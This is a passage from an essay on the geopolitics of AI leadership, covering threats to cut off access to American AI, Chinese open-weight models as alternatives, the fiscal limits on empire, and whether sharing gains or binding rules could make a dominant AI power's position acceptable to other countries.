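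Dependence of this kind might sustain an order for some time, even if weaker states neither feared war nor believed in the leader's right to rule. According to Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War*, the Trump administration has increasingly tied access to American AI to trade, security and diplomatic negotiations. Even a country with excellent researchers could be exposed. In *The Two Empires of AI*, Tugendhat and Ahlberg warn that American export controls could extend to AI experts in Britain in a crisis. CFR notes that AI companies themselves could also cut off weaker states in a dispute.

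The power of a threat to cut off American AI depends on the alternatives. Users can adapt Chinese open-weight models to local languages and run them without a giant data centre, according to CIGI's *Sovereignty by Download*. Researchers in Montreal have trained a version of one on 20 African languages. Nobody can remotely switch off a downloaded model. The best of these models are only about four months behind American ones, so a country that lost access to American AI today would have to switch models and accept a short lag. If progress accelerated, that lag would put the country at a greater disadvantage and make the threat much more powerful.

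Using the threat also weakens it. After the June cut-off, every government that runs a ministry on American models has a reason to keep a second supplier ready, which in November 2026 would usually have meant a Chinese one. A leader that wanted lasting dependence would therefore do best to threaten rarely and supply reliably, which is close to the restraint Ikenberry recommends.

The essay on AI empires itself includes an argument against relying on control. In its account, empires fail mainly because holding their possessions exhausts their money, their subjects' consent or their elites' loyalty, and the longest-lived empires worked through informal cooperation with local elites. This fits awkwardly with Ferguson's dismissal of the liberal order, since much of what Ikenberry calls consent is cooperation of that kind. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt also doubt that a great power can afford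 technological leadership, worldwide commitments and generous welfare at the same time. In 2024 the US government spent more on interest (about $881 billion) than on defence (about $874 billion).

Andrew Watt objects that debt in a country's own currency is not a crushing burden, and that the essay barely mentions Europe, which could keep its own chokepoints. The financial argument also weakens if AI brings the growth its builders hope for, because a leader with an economy several times as large could pay for all three.

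### Shared benefits and binding rules

As the gap widened, the leader could give away a smaller share of its output and still raise other countries' income by the same percentage. If it gave away a fraction *f* of its output, and its output were *R* times that of all other countries combined, their income would rise by a fraction *f* × *R*. The American ratio is now about 0.35, so giving away 5 per cent of American output would raise other countries' income by less than 2 per cent. If the leader produced nine tenths of world output, *R* would be 9, and giving away the same 5 per cent would raise their income by 45 per cent and leave the leader with about 86 per cent of the world's income.

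Large payments from the leader could make many governments content, especially poor ones. The Marshall Plan, under which the United States gave western Europe about $13 billion between 1948 and 1952, earned much goodwill for between 1 and 2 per cent of American output a year. But Washington was then competing with Moscow for Europe's loyalty, and it let the recipients help decide how to divide the money. A leader without a rival would have less reason to seek other countries' loyalty or give them a say. Countries that relied on its payments would also have more to lose by displeasing it, so payments meant to make their dependence tolerable could also deepen it.

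A leader that no longer needs anyone loses little by breaking binding rules. Patell and Guest identified the same problem with promises of restraint to rivals. The institutions Ikenberry describes restrained the United States partly because leaving them would have meant losing bases, trade and help against the Soviet Union. Similar agreements would restrain an AI leader much less once robots had replaced its foreign suppliers.

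Both arrangements would be more convincing if other countries owned something the leader could not simply withdraw. They might hold shares in the AI companies, run part of the computing capacity on their own soil, or keep full copies of the models their hospitals and ministries use. Each would narrow the gap a little, so a leader might refuse. Other countries have the best chance of winning these concessions while the leader still has to buy its chip-making machines from the Netherlands and its rare earths from China.
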